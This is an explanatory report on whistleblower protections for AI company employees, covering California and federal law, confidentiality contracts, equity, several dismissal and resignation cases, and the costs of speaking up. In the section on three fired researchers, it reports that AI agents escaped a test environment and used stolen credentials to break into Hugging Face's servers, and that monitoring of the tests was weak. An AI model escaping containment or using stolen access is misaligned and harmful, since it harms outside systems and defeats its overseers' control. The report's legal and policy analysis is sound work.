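# State whistleblower protections for AI employees: what a law should contain, and why speaking up costs more than quitting

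## What does a whistleblower law do, and what protected AI employees before there were AI laws?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate against a worker for reporting, whether by firing, demoting or threatening them or by taking away their shares. In the United States, these rules come from Congress, state legislatures and judges, and they differ widely. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build the most capable models test them in private, and the people who run the tests can learn of a danger before any regulator or customer does. California's law for these employees took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Until then, they relied on rules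 that legislators and courts had made for other industries or for workers in general, and those rules still matter where the new laws don't apply.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes the standard case as an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could fire him for it, the next person would keep quiet, and the public would lose the information. An employee who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or the old job back. These remedies come after the retaliation, and the law rarely prevents a dismissal.

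### Employment at will

Most American employees work "at will," which means either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none. Montana is the exception. Employers need good cause to fire workers there, including remote staff (National Law Review, 2025). Elsewhere, a whistleblower law makes it illegal to fire someone for whistleblowing but doesn't restrict any other reason for dismissal.

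*Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, shows how the rule works when no such law applies. George Geary had sold steel pipe to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years when he came to believe that a new high-pressure casing had not been tested enough and endangered its users. His superiors told him to follow directions. He agreed, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-examined the casing, withdrew it from the market, and dismissed Geary.

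The court accepted his account as true for the purposes of the appeal but ruled against him. The majority inferred that he "had made a nuisance of himself" and held that his dismissal violated no "clear mandate of public policy". It worried that a constant threat of lawsuits would inhibit employers in judging their staff. It also noted that Geary was a salesman with no claim to expertise in safety, and that he had bypassed his immediate superiors. Justice Roberts dissented, writing that Geary had been right about the pipe and that the company might well have fired him for keeping silent.

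The majority's phrase about public policy refers to the public-policy exception, the one limit that judges themselves have placed on at-will dismissal for reasons like these. Under this exception, an employer may not fire someone if doing so violates a well-established state policy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) gives the example of firing a worker for seeking compensation after an injury on the job. Thomson Reuters counts 42 states that recognise the exception, and New York is not one of them. NCSL, the association of state legislatures, describes the at-will presumption as strong and the exceptions as hard to prove even where they exist.

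A later California case came out the other way from Geary's. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts said that he had lost his job for telling his supervisors that the company was shipping defective parts. According to FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update*, the California Supreme Court revived his claim by five votes to two because administrative regulations can be a source of public policy. Geary had given much the same warning to much the same people, though in a different state and a generation earlier. Unlike Green, he could not name a regulation to support his warning, and that difference still matters for AI.

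An AI safety tester would have a better case than Geary in one respect, since the Pennsylvania majority conceded that the power to dismiss is most open to abuse when an employee must exercise expert judgment about product safety. She could cite that concession, but it is too uncertain to risk her career on. LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower can seldom predict whether a court will find a public policy that fits the facts.

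### Three tests, and the federal patchwork

Whistleblower statutes offer more certainty because they all set three conditions in advance: who may speak, about what, and to whom. A report that meets all three is a protected disclosure, and an employer who punishes the worker for it breaks the law. If the report fails any condition, the worker has no more protection under that statute than Geary had.

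Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect and where a report may go. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives on whistleblowers, notes that some federal laws cover job applicants, interns and volunteers, while others cover only employees. Some protect a report only if it goes to a named audience, such as Congress or an inspector general; others protect statements to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, observes that covering contractors strengthens accountability but may require developers to build additional reporting channels. A worker usually has to show only that she had reasonable cause to believe her employer did wrong, not that it did.

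No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry or subject at a time, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, said in July 2026 that it enforced 25 of them. One protects railway workers who report breaches of rail-safety law, and another protects employees of food companies. The technology industry has no such statute, so an AI employee must rely on a law written for another purpose. That might be the Occupational Safety and Health Act, if the hazard is in the workplace, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects certain reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The first gives workers only 30 days to file a complaint, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

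Whether an employee is protected can also depend on which agency she tells. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, invites tips from the public. But GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that the FTC has no power to protect the people who send them. OSHA cannot take up their complaints either. An engineer who told the FTC that her company was deceiving customers about a model's safety would have to rely on state law for protection.

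All fifty states and the District of Columbia have laws against retaliation of some kind. GAO cites a Congressional Research Service compilation with over 1,400 entries, many of them limited to subjects such as transport, insurance or the care of vulnerable people. For AI employees, California's general statute matters far more than the rest, because most of the companies that develop the leading models have their headquarters there.

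### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, protects an employee who passes on information that she has reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She may take it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the section does not list journalists.

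Within those limits the section is strong. It protects employees from retaliation for refusing to take part in unlawful activity, and it protects those who have not yet reported anything but whose employer believes they may. It also covers what lawyers call duty speech, a warning that someone gives as part of her job. This matters a good deal at an AI company, where a safety tester's whole job may be to report what a model can do. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies.

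California's legislature built up its whistleblower law in stages. The original 1984 law protected only reports to government. The legislature amended it in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and extended it to internal reports in 2013. The California Supreme Court recounts this history in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023), a case about a nightclub bartender who complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court had held that she "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew he had not paid her. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already knows its content. Without that ruling, many warnings inside AI companies would have no legal protection, because the managers who receive them have often seen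 the same test results.

Section 1102.5 is weak because it covers only reports of legal violations. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, after a little work to get around its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a member of the testing team takes the results to a government agency. She is an employee and has gone to a permitted recipient, but unless the release breaks some law or regulation, the statute would not protect her the way it protected the bartender who complained about three unpaid shifts.

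The company's breach of its own promises might not help her either. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can release a model in breach of its published safety policy without violating any existing law. She could look for something illegal, such as a false statement to investors, or, if she were fired, argue that the company had violated public policy. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law site *OnLabor*, thinks such a claim could succeed, but argues that people will not come forward just because they might be able to sue.

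Other legislatures had already written a broader test. Illinois protects employees of any company who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. On LawAI's reading, such a law applies even if no rule was broken, so the same tester in Chicago would have had the kind of information the law covers. The gap in California therefore came from the legislature's choice of wording, and the new state AI laws narrow it for some employees.

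### Confidentiality contracts and trade secrets

Two other bodies of law discourage employees from speaking up, and the first is contract law. Technology companies commonly require new staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal confidential information. Some also use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. OpenAI's use of these in its exit contracts caused a scandal in 2024. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't count on that.

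Specialists told GAO that broadly worded agreements deter employees from speaking up even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable and would have to pay to find out. FTC officials described agreements that require signers to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. Because of such terms, some people had declined to talk to the commission, and others had talked only after alerting the company under investigation, which could then prepare its answers.

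Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but does not mention contracts. LawAI criticised the same wording in an early draft of California's AI law because it would probably miss agreements that a company makes with individuals. Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement may not stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The SEC goes further by taking action against companies whose agreements impede reports to it. By November 2024 it had brought 32 enforcement actions over this and other kinds of obstruction, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. The California act protects only disclosures of unlawful acts, and the SEC's rules protect only reports of possible securities violations, so neither would help the tester in the weapons example.

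The second body of law covers trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Test results, training methods and the numerical weights that make up a model can all qualify. An owner can sue over a wrongful disclosure, and federal law punishes theft with up to ten years in prison.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also use it in a court filing under seal. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants. If an employer's confidentiality agreement neither mentions the immunity nor refers to a policy that covers it,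 the employer cannot recover punitive damages or attorney's fees under federal law from an employee who had no notice.

The immunity covers an employee who discloses a suspected violation of law, even if she turns out to be wrong. It does not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, or any disclosure to a newspaper, and it does not permit her to break into files. It protects her from liability under trade secret law but does not expressly bar her employer from firing her. Section 1102.5 also has an exemption for action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. An employee could therefore be safe from a trade secret suit and still have to contest her dismissal.

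Companies have good reasons to want secrecy. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could get the results of years of research by hiring one well-placed engineer, and developers would have less reason to fund that research. Safety can require secrecy too. A public account of exactly how a model helps with a weapon might instruct people who want to build one, and stolen weights could give a hostile government the model itself. These are strong arguments against protecting unlimited publication, but much weaker ones against protecting a confidential report to an official who can keep it secure. LawAI therefore suggests a designated government office, so that employees can warn of danger without exposing what companies need to hide.

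### How employees come to own shares, and when they can sell

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, or in units that later turn into shares. These vest, meaning that they become the employee's in instalments as long as she stays. Suppose a company grants an engineer 4,800 shares over four years. On a common schedule, the first 1,200 vest after one year and another 100 vest each month after that. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 2,400 shares, her vested equity, and normally loses the 2,400 that are unvested.

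Employees who own shares in a private company often cannot sell them when they want to. Employees of a listed company can sell their shares on a stock exchange on most days, subject to the company's rules on insider dealing. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, and its contracts usually restrict sales to outsiders. Its employees may have to wait until the company lists on an exchange, until someone buys it, or until it arranges a tender offer, in which staff may sell some of their shares at a set price. The company usually has a large say in when that happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

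When a company fires an engineer, her shares normally stop vesting immediately. Under employment at will, the company doesn't have to give a reason for firing her or for ending her share instalments, unless her contract says otherwise. The shares she already holds may be worth a lot on paper, but she may not be able to sell them to pay a lawyer until the next tender offer.

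## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders learned of it so late.

### OpenAI's exit contracts and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article that argues for a federal law. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts that he disclosed his refusal on the web forum LessWrong. Within days of press reports about the terms, OpenAI dropped them and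 told former employees that it would not enforce them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to do so.

No court ruled on the contracts, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully have cancelled the shares. A whistleblower statute would have done little to protect Kokotajlo, because OpenAI threatened his shares when he refused to sign a contract, not because he reported anything. California's Silenced No More Act would not have helped him either, since he wanted to warn about risks that were not illegal. It is also impossible to tell from this case how many people had something to say but signed anyway, because they would have left no public trace.

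In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

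The letter proposed four commitments for companies. They would stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who criticise them over risks, and would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also support a culture of open criticism, and would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This last commitment went furthest beyond what section 1102.5 protects. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the aim as letting researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation.

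The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, still works there, according to AIWI. But most of the signatories came from OpenAI, and his case is weak evidence of how that company would have treated its own staff.

In July 2024 Whistleblowers Blog reported that other, anonymous whistleblowers at OpenAI had filed a complaint about the company with the SEC. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, then wrote to Altman after press reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. They asked whether its employee agreements had kept people from telling regulators about risks. In the letter, published by Schatz's office, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to adopt strict non-retaliation policies and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did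 the same.

OpenAI had also fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner gave his side. He had written a memo about the need to protect model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident he shared it with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. By his account, OpenAI later fired him for a leak, because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

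Aschenbrenner's warning to the board and the alleged leak were separate acts, so OpenAI could have objected to either or both. If OpenAI gave him an official warning for going to the board, as he says, then it did hold that against him at the time, but this would not establish why it fired him.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed a product launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch in the preceding weeks and had raised concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode", according to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and gave the reason as "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

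The main public evidence for retaliation is the timing, which is weak in her case. An executive who works on safety may object to launches often, so a dismissal for any reason could easily come a few weeks after an objection. But a company that wanted to remove a critic would have good reason to cite something unrelated. To tell whether the dismissal was retaliation, an outsider would need to know who made the decision, when the complaint against her arrived, and how the company had treated other people accused of the same thing. OpenAI has those records, and they would normally come out only in a lawsuit.

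Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the people still at the company will notice. That is a fair worry, but under California's contributing-factor test, a worker only has to show that her report played some part in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

The test applies only if the employee's report qualifies for protection. Under section 1102.5, a warning that the product would expose children to illegal material might qualify, but an argument that the launch was unwise would not, even if it turned out to be right.

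### The xAI engineer who sued

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) sets out his allegations. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and rose to a leadership post within months. He says he repeatedly complained to the company about its neglect of safety, particularly in its chatbot, Grok. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that his warnings covered discriminatory bias.

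According to the lawsuit, Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions to test the company's systems properly and rejected the safeguards that Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, so the first public account of the dismissal came only from Kim.

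A firing just before a safety presentation suggests retaliation more strongly than one that merely follows an objection, because it would have stopped a specific warning from reaching specific people. Ba may still have decided earlier to dismiss Kim for another reason, without considering the timing. Messages between Ba and other managers could help show why Ba fired Kim, and a lawsuit gives Kim a way to request them.

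Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, and seeks unspecified damages. He lost his job more than three months before California's AI law took effect, so he has to rely on older rules. His lawyers seem to have written the complaint with the limits of those rules in mind. In it, Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This ties his warnings to illegal conduct, as section 1102.5 requires, though xAI could respond that he only predicted violations and did not disclose any.

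Kim's wrongful-discharge claim gives him a second route, through the public-policy exception. Naming a specific regulation, as the aircraft inspector could in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.*, would help that claim.

Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX planned to go public in what would be the largest initial public offering ever. The timing put pressure on the company and drew attention to the case, but it does not affect whether his account is true. The week before he filed, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, had announced that he would be its president.

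### The three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and that METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

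The three fired employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific acts. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

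Korbak and Wang say the company gave them different reasons. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the explanation, given only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak replied in public that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

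Wang's version should be the easiest to check. If she asked for the access to end, the IT department should have a record of her request, and email logs may show whether she opened the account afterwards. OpenAI has not published either record.

On 8 October the three released a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. The site had published an article on the subject on 1 September. The three also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and they wrote that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

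The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR and other auditors less access. They said colleagues had become "afraid to speak". That may well be true, but the claim comes from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

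According to reports later in October, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

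Disappearing messages fit both accounts, since someone leaking secrets might turn them on, but so might someone who just wants private conversations to stay private. If the messages are gone, the best evidence of whether Greenblatt received anything confidential is gone too, and that could hurt the researchers as much as the company.

Even if the three are right about the motive, California law might not protect them. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, and neither is among the recipients listed in section 1102.5. Korbak could fairly argue that OpenAI shouldn't treat his conversations with METR as misconduct when it had assigned him to have them, but that wouldn't make METR a listed recipient. The section is more likely to protect any concerns that the three raised with their own managers, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.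 California's AI law was also in force by then, but it protects only employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents, and Wang's post might not qualify.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They asked the company eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. These included what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

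Answers to these questions would help establish a motive, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to respond. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, and there is no public sign that any of the three has sued or settled. In August, Casar had led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security incidents. He called OpenAI's response insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

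The lawmakers also wrote in their October letter that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the *New York Times*, and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its late-August reply to Casar.

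There is some evidence about whether the employees' warning was correct in this case, while the public knows little about that in the disputes over dismissals. On the day of the House letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers who built those monitors knew what had happened, so the replay does not prove that better monitoring would have caught the agents in July. But it suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness. They had told people with the power to fix it, as the law encourages employees to do, and the executives prioritized the schedule.

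### Researchers who resigned in public

Employees who resign can explain why they left, which avoids the argument over motive. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that the company had given his team far too few resources and that its culture had become hostile to safety work. He soon joined Anthropic, a rival, to head a new team, according to Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup*.

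Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, left in October 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons. He then founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Kokotajlo had similarly told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was appropriate. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group.

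The most widely read resignation came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026), the posts also united three senators with opposing views on AI behind one piece of legislation.

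Leike, Brundage and Kokotajlo all found prominent work in the field after resigning, but so did Kim, whom xAI had fired. All four are unusually well known and have skills in high demand, so their careers are a poor guide to what a junior tester could expect. Former employees who struggled to find work after speaking out would also have less reason to publicise their experience. The resignations therefore can't show that quitting is safe for employees, or that it does them less harm than reporting. That comparison depends on pay, shares and legal risk.

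Coxon also gave a different kind of warning from the two OpenAI employees. He told the public that two companies were racing towards a dangerous technology, which many people inside and outside the industry had already said. The two employees told their executives about a specific fault in how the company tested its models, while the company could still correct it.

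## Why does speaking up cost more than quitting?

An employee who thinks her company is doing something dangerous can leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "exit" and "voice". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay looking back on his 1970 book of the same name, Hirschman (1980) wrote that he had treated exit as generally costless, except for people who felt loyal to the organisation, while voice typically took time and effort, and perhaps money.

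The book was largely about customers and members, but the contrast also applies to employees. An engineer can resign without anyone's agreement and without proving that her worries were justified, and other companies may compete to hire her. If she reports a danger instead, she has to persuade somebody to act, and she may fail. If she succeeds, nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers who won't know they were at risk.

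Everyone who knows about a danger has a reason to wait. Suppose twenty people have seen the same worrying test result. Each may want the company to fix the problem but prefer that one of the other nineteen report it. Hirschman thought that much of what looks like apathy about public issues is the hope that someone else will make the effort.

### An engineer paid half in shares

An engineer at a leading AI company might earn a salary of $280,000 and receive another $280,000 in shares each year. One year into a four-year grant, she would own $280,000 of vested shares, which she has not yet had a chance to sell, and have $840,000 still to vest. These figures are realistic. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a proposed federal law, cites self-reported data that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to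 57% of it in equity. For simplicity, this example ignores tax and keeps the share price constant.

If she resigns, she gives up the $840,000, but she would have had to work three more years to get it. A new employer that wants her badly enough can offer a grant of equal value, in which case she earns $1.68 million over the next three years whether she stays or leaves. If her best offer is a quarter lower, at $420,000 a year, quitting costs her $420,000 over those three years. She can negotiate before she resigns, so she knows the cost in advance.

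Now suppose she reports a danger and the company fires her. She loses the same unvested shares, on a date the company picks. Over the next three years, she loses $280,000 in pay from six months without work and another $350,000 because her new job pays a quarter less than the old one. She also spends $100,000 on lawyers. She ends up with $950,000, which is $730,000 less than if she had quit for a matching offer.

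The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If she finds an equally good job after one month and never needs a lawyer, dismissal costs her only about $47,000.

Two other risks are harder to estimate in dollars. The company could sue her for revealing confidential information, and it could leave her out of its next tender offer, which would prevent her from selling her $280,000 of vested shares.

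The company may also decide not to fire her. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that 20 to 30% of the well-known whistleblowers they studied were unjustly fired. If the engineer's chance of dismissal is one in four, speaking up costs her $182,500 on average, a quarter of $730,000. Quitting costs her less than that if she has a matching offer, but $420,000 if every other job pays a quarter less.

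In money alone, then, speaking up costs more than quitting for people who have good offers elsewhere or face a high risk of retaliation. Many AI researchers have such offers. Beri and Baker mention a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The average loss of $182,500 also understates the problem for someone with a mortgage, who may worry more about the one-in-four chance of losing $730,000.

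### What happened to whistleblowers' careers

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 27 cases an employee exposed the fraud, and ten of those employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 who were identified, 14 (82%) were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Many employees also reported having to change industries, and often towns, to escape harassment. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

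The 82% combines three outcomes that differ greatly in severity, so it doesn't show how many people lost their jobs. It is also based on only 17 people, so two or three different cases would have changed it noticeably. The economists did not compare the 17 with their colleagues, and a company that has just admitted to fraud may well cut staff who said nothing, too. In the five cases that involved a wrongful-dismissal suit, the economists could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for raising the problem internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in retaliation for being fired.

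The figure may also understate what most employees would face. People who expect severe retaliation tend to keep quiet, so those who speak up are likely to have less to lose, as the economists themselves point out. The ten anonymous employees are a reason to think the figure is too high, since some of them may have escaped retaliation altogether.

For other occupations, the economists had comparison groups. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. When a whistleblowing auditor was replaced, the client had initiated the change in 91% of cases. None of the 17 journalists who broke the news of a fraud was demoted within a year, compared with 12% of 154 journalists in similar posts. Companies pay their auditors and employees but not the journalists who write about them,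 which suggests that much of the harm to whistleblowers comes from depending on the organisation they expose.

Beri and Baker's results are milder. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Speaking up harmed the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57% of cases, had little or no effect in 23 to 40%, and helped in 17 to 30%. The figures are ranges because the published record did not settle some cases.

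Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the kinds of people they cover. About 43% of Beri and Baker's cases involved government bodies, and a few of the whistleblowers never worked for the organisation they exposed. Erin Brockovich, their example of someone who benefited, received $2.5 million after the case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She didn't work for the utility, so she had no job there to lose.

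Their sample also contains only famous people whose warnings got through. Someone who reported a danger, lost her job and never persuaded anyone would not appear on either list, and her career probably suffered more than theirs. So the share of whistleblowers who end up better off is likely lower than 17 to 30%.

Whistleblowing can also harm people's health and social lives. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. They also suggest that the social consequences could be severe in AI because the industry is relatively tight-knit. A hiring manager may have heard the former employer's account before the interview, but may also have heard the whistleblower's account and admire them for speaking up.

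### Five choices compared

The engineer can quit, say nothing, or make a report, and she can choose who receives it. No study compares the risks of these choices at AI companies, so the likelihoods below are rough judgements. The dollar amounts come from the example.

| Choice | What she could lose | How likely the loss is | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | No pay or shares; possible legal trouble if she took part in wrongdoing | Low | The public, if the danger is real |
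| Leave quietly | $840,000 in unvested shares; access to evidence and colleagues | Certain, though a new employer may replace the shares | The employee, and the public if nobody else reports |
| Report inside | Promotion and goodwill; her job and unvested shares if managers retaliate | Depends on the managers and on how unwelcome the report is | Mostly the employee |
| Report to government | The same, plus legal fees | Lower if the agency keeps her name secret and the company can't guess it | The employee; the company, if the agency investigates |
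| Go public | The same, plus damages if the company sues and a greater risk to her next job | Probably the highest, since the law protects few public statements | The employee and her family; the company's reputation |

An employee usually loses the least by staying silent, but silence is not always safe. Six of the 17 named employees in the fraud study seem to have spoken up partly to avoid legal liability. An engineer who signs a safety report she knows is false may have more to fear from staying silent than one who only overhears a worrying conversation.

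Reporting a problem internally is often the mildest way to speak up, because managers can fix it without a scandal and the employee reveals no secrets to outsiders. But the people who receive her report may have caused the problem, and they also control her pay. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone within the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. This doesn't show that internal reports usually fail, because cases that a manager quietly resolved would rarely become famous. But it does mean that an employee who starts by reporting internally should consider what she will do if nobody listens.

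An outside reviewer hired by the company gives employees an option between speaking up to management and quitting. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that staff may tell such a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. If the reviewer interviews everyone on a team, management can't easily tell who raised what, so each person has some cover that an engineer who asks for a private meeting lacks.

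A government agency can offer to keep a whistleblower's name secret, but this helps less in a small team. If three people ran a test and a regulator asks about its results, the company has only three people to suspect. An engineer thinking of speaking up would also want legal advice on whether her information qualifies for protection, and she would have to pay for it before knowing whether anyone will retaliate.

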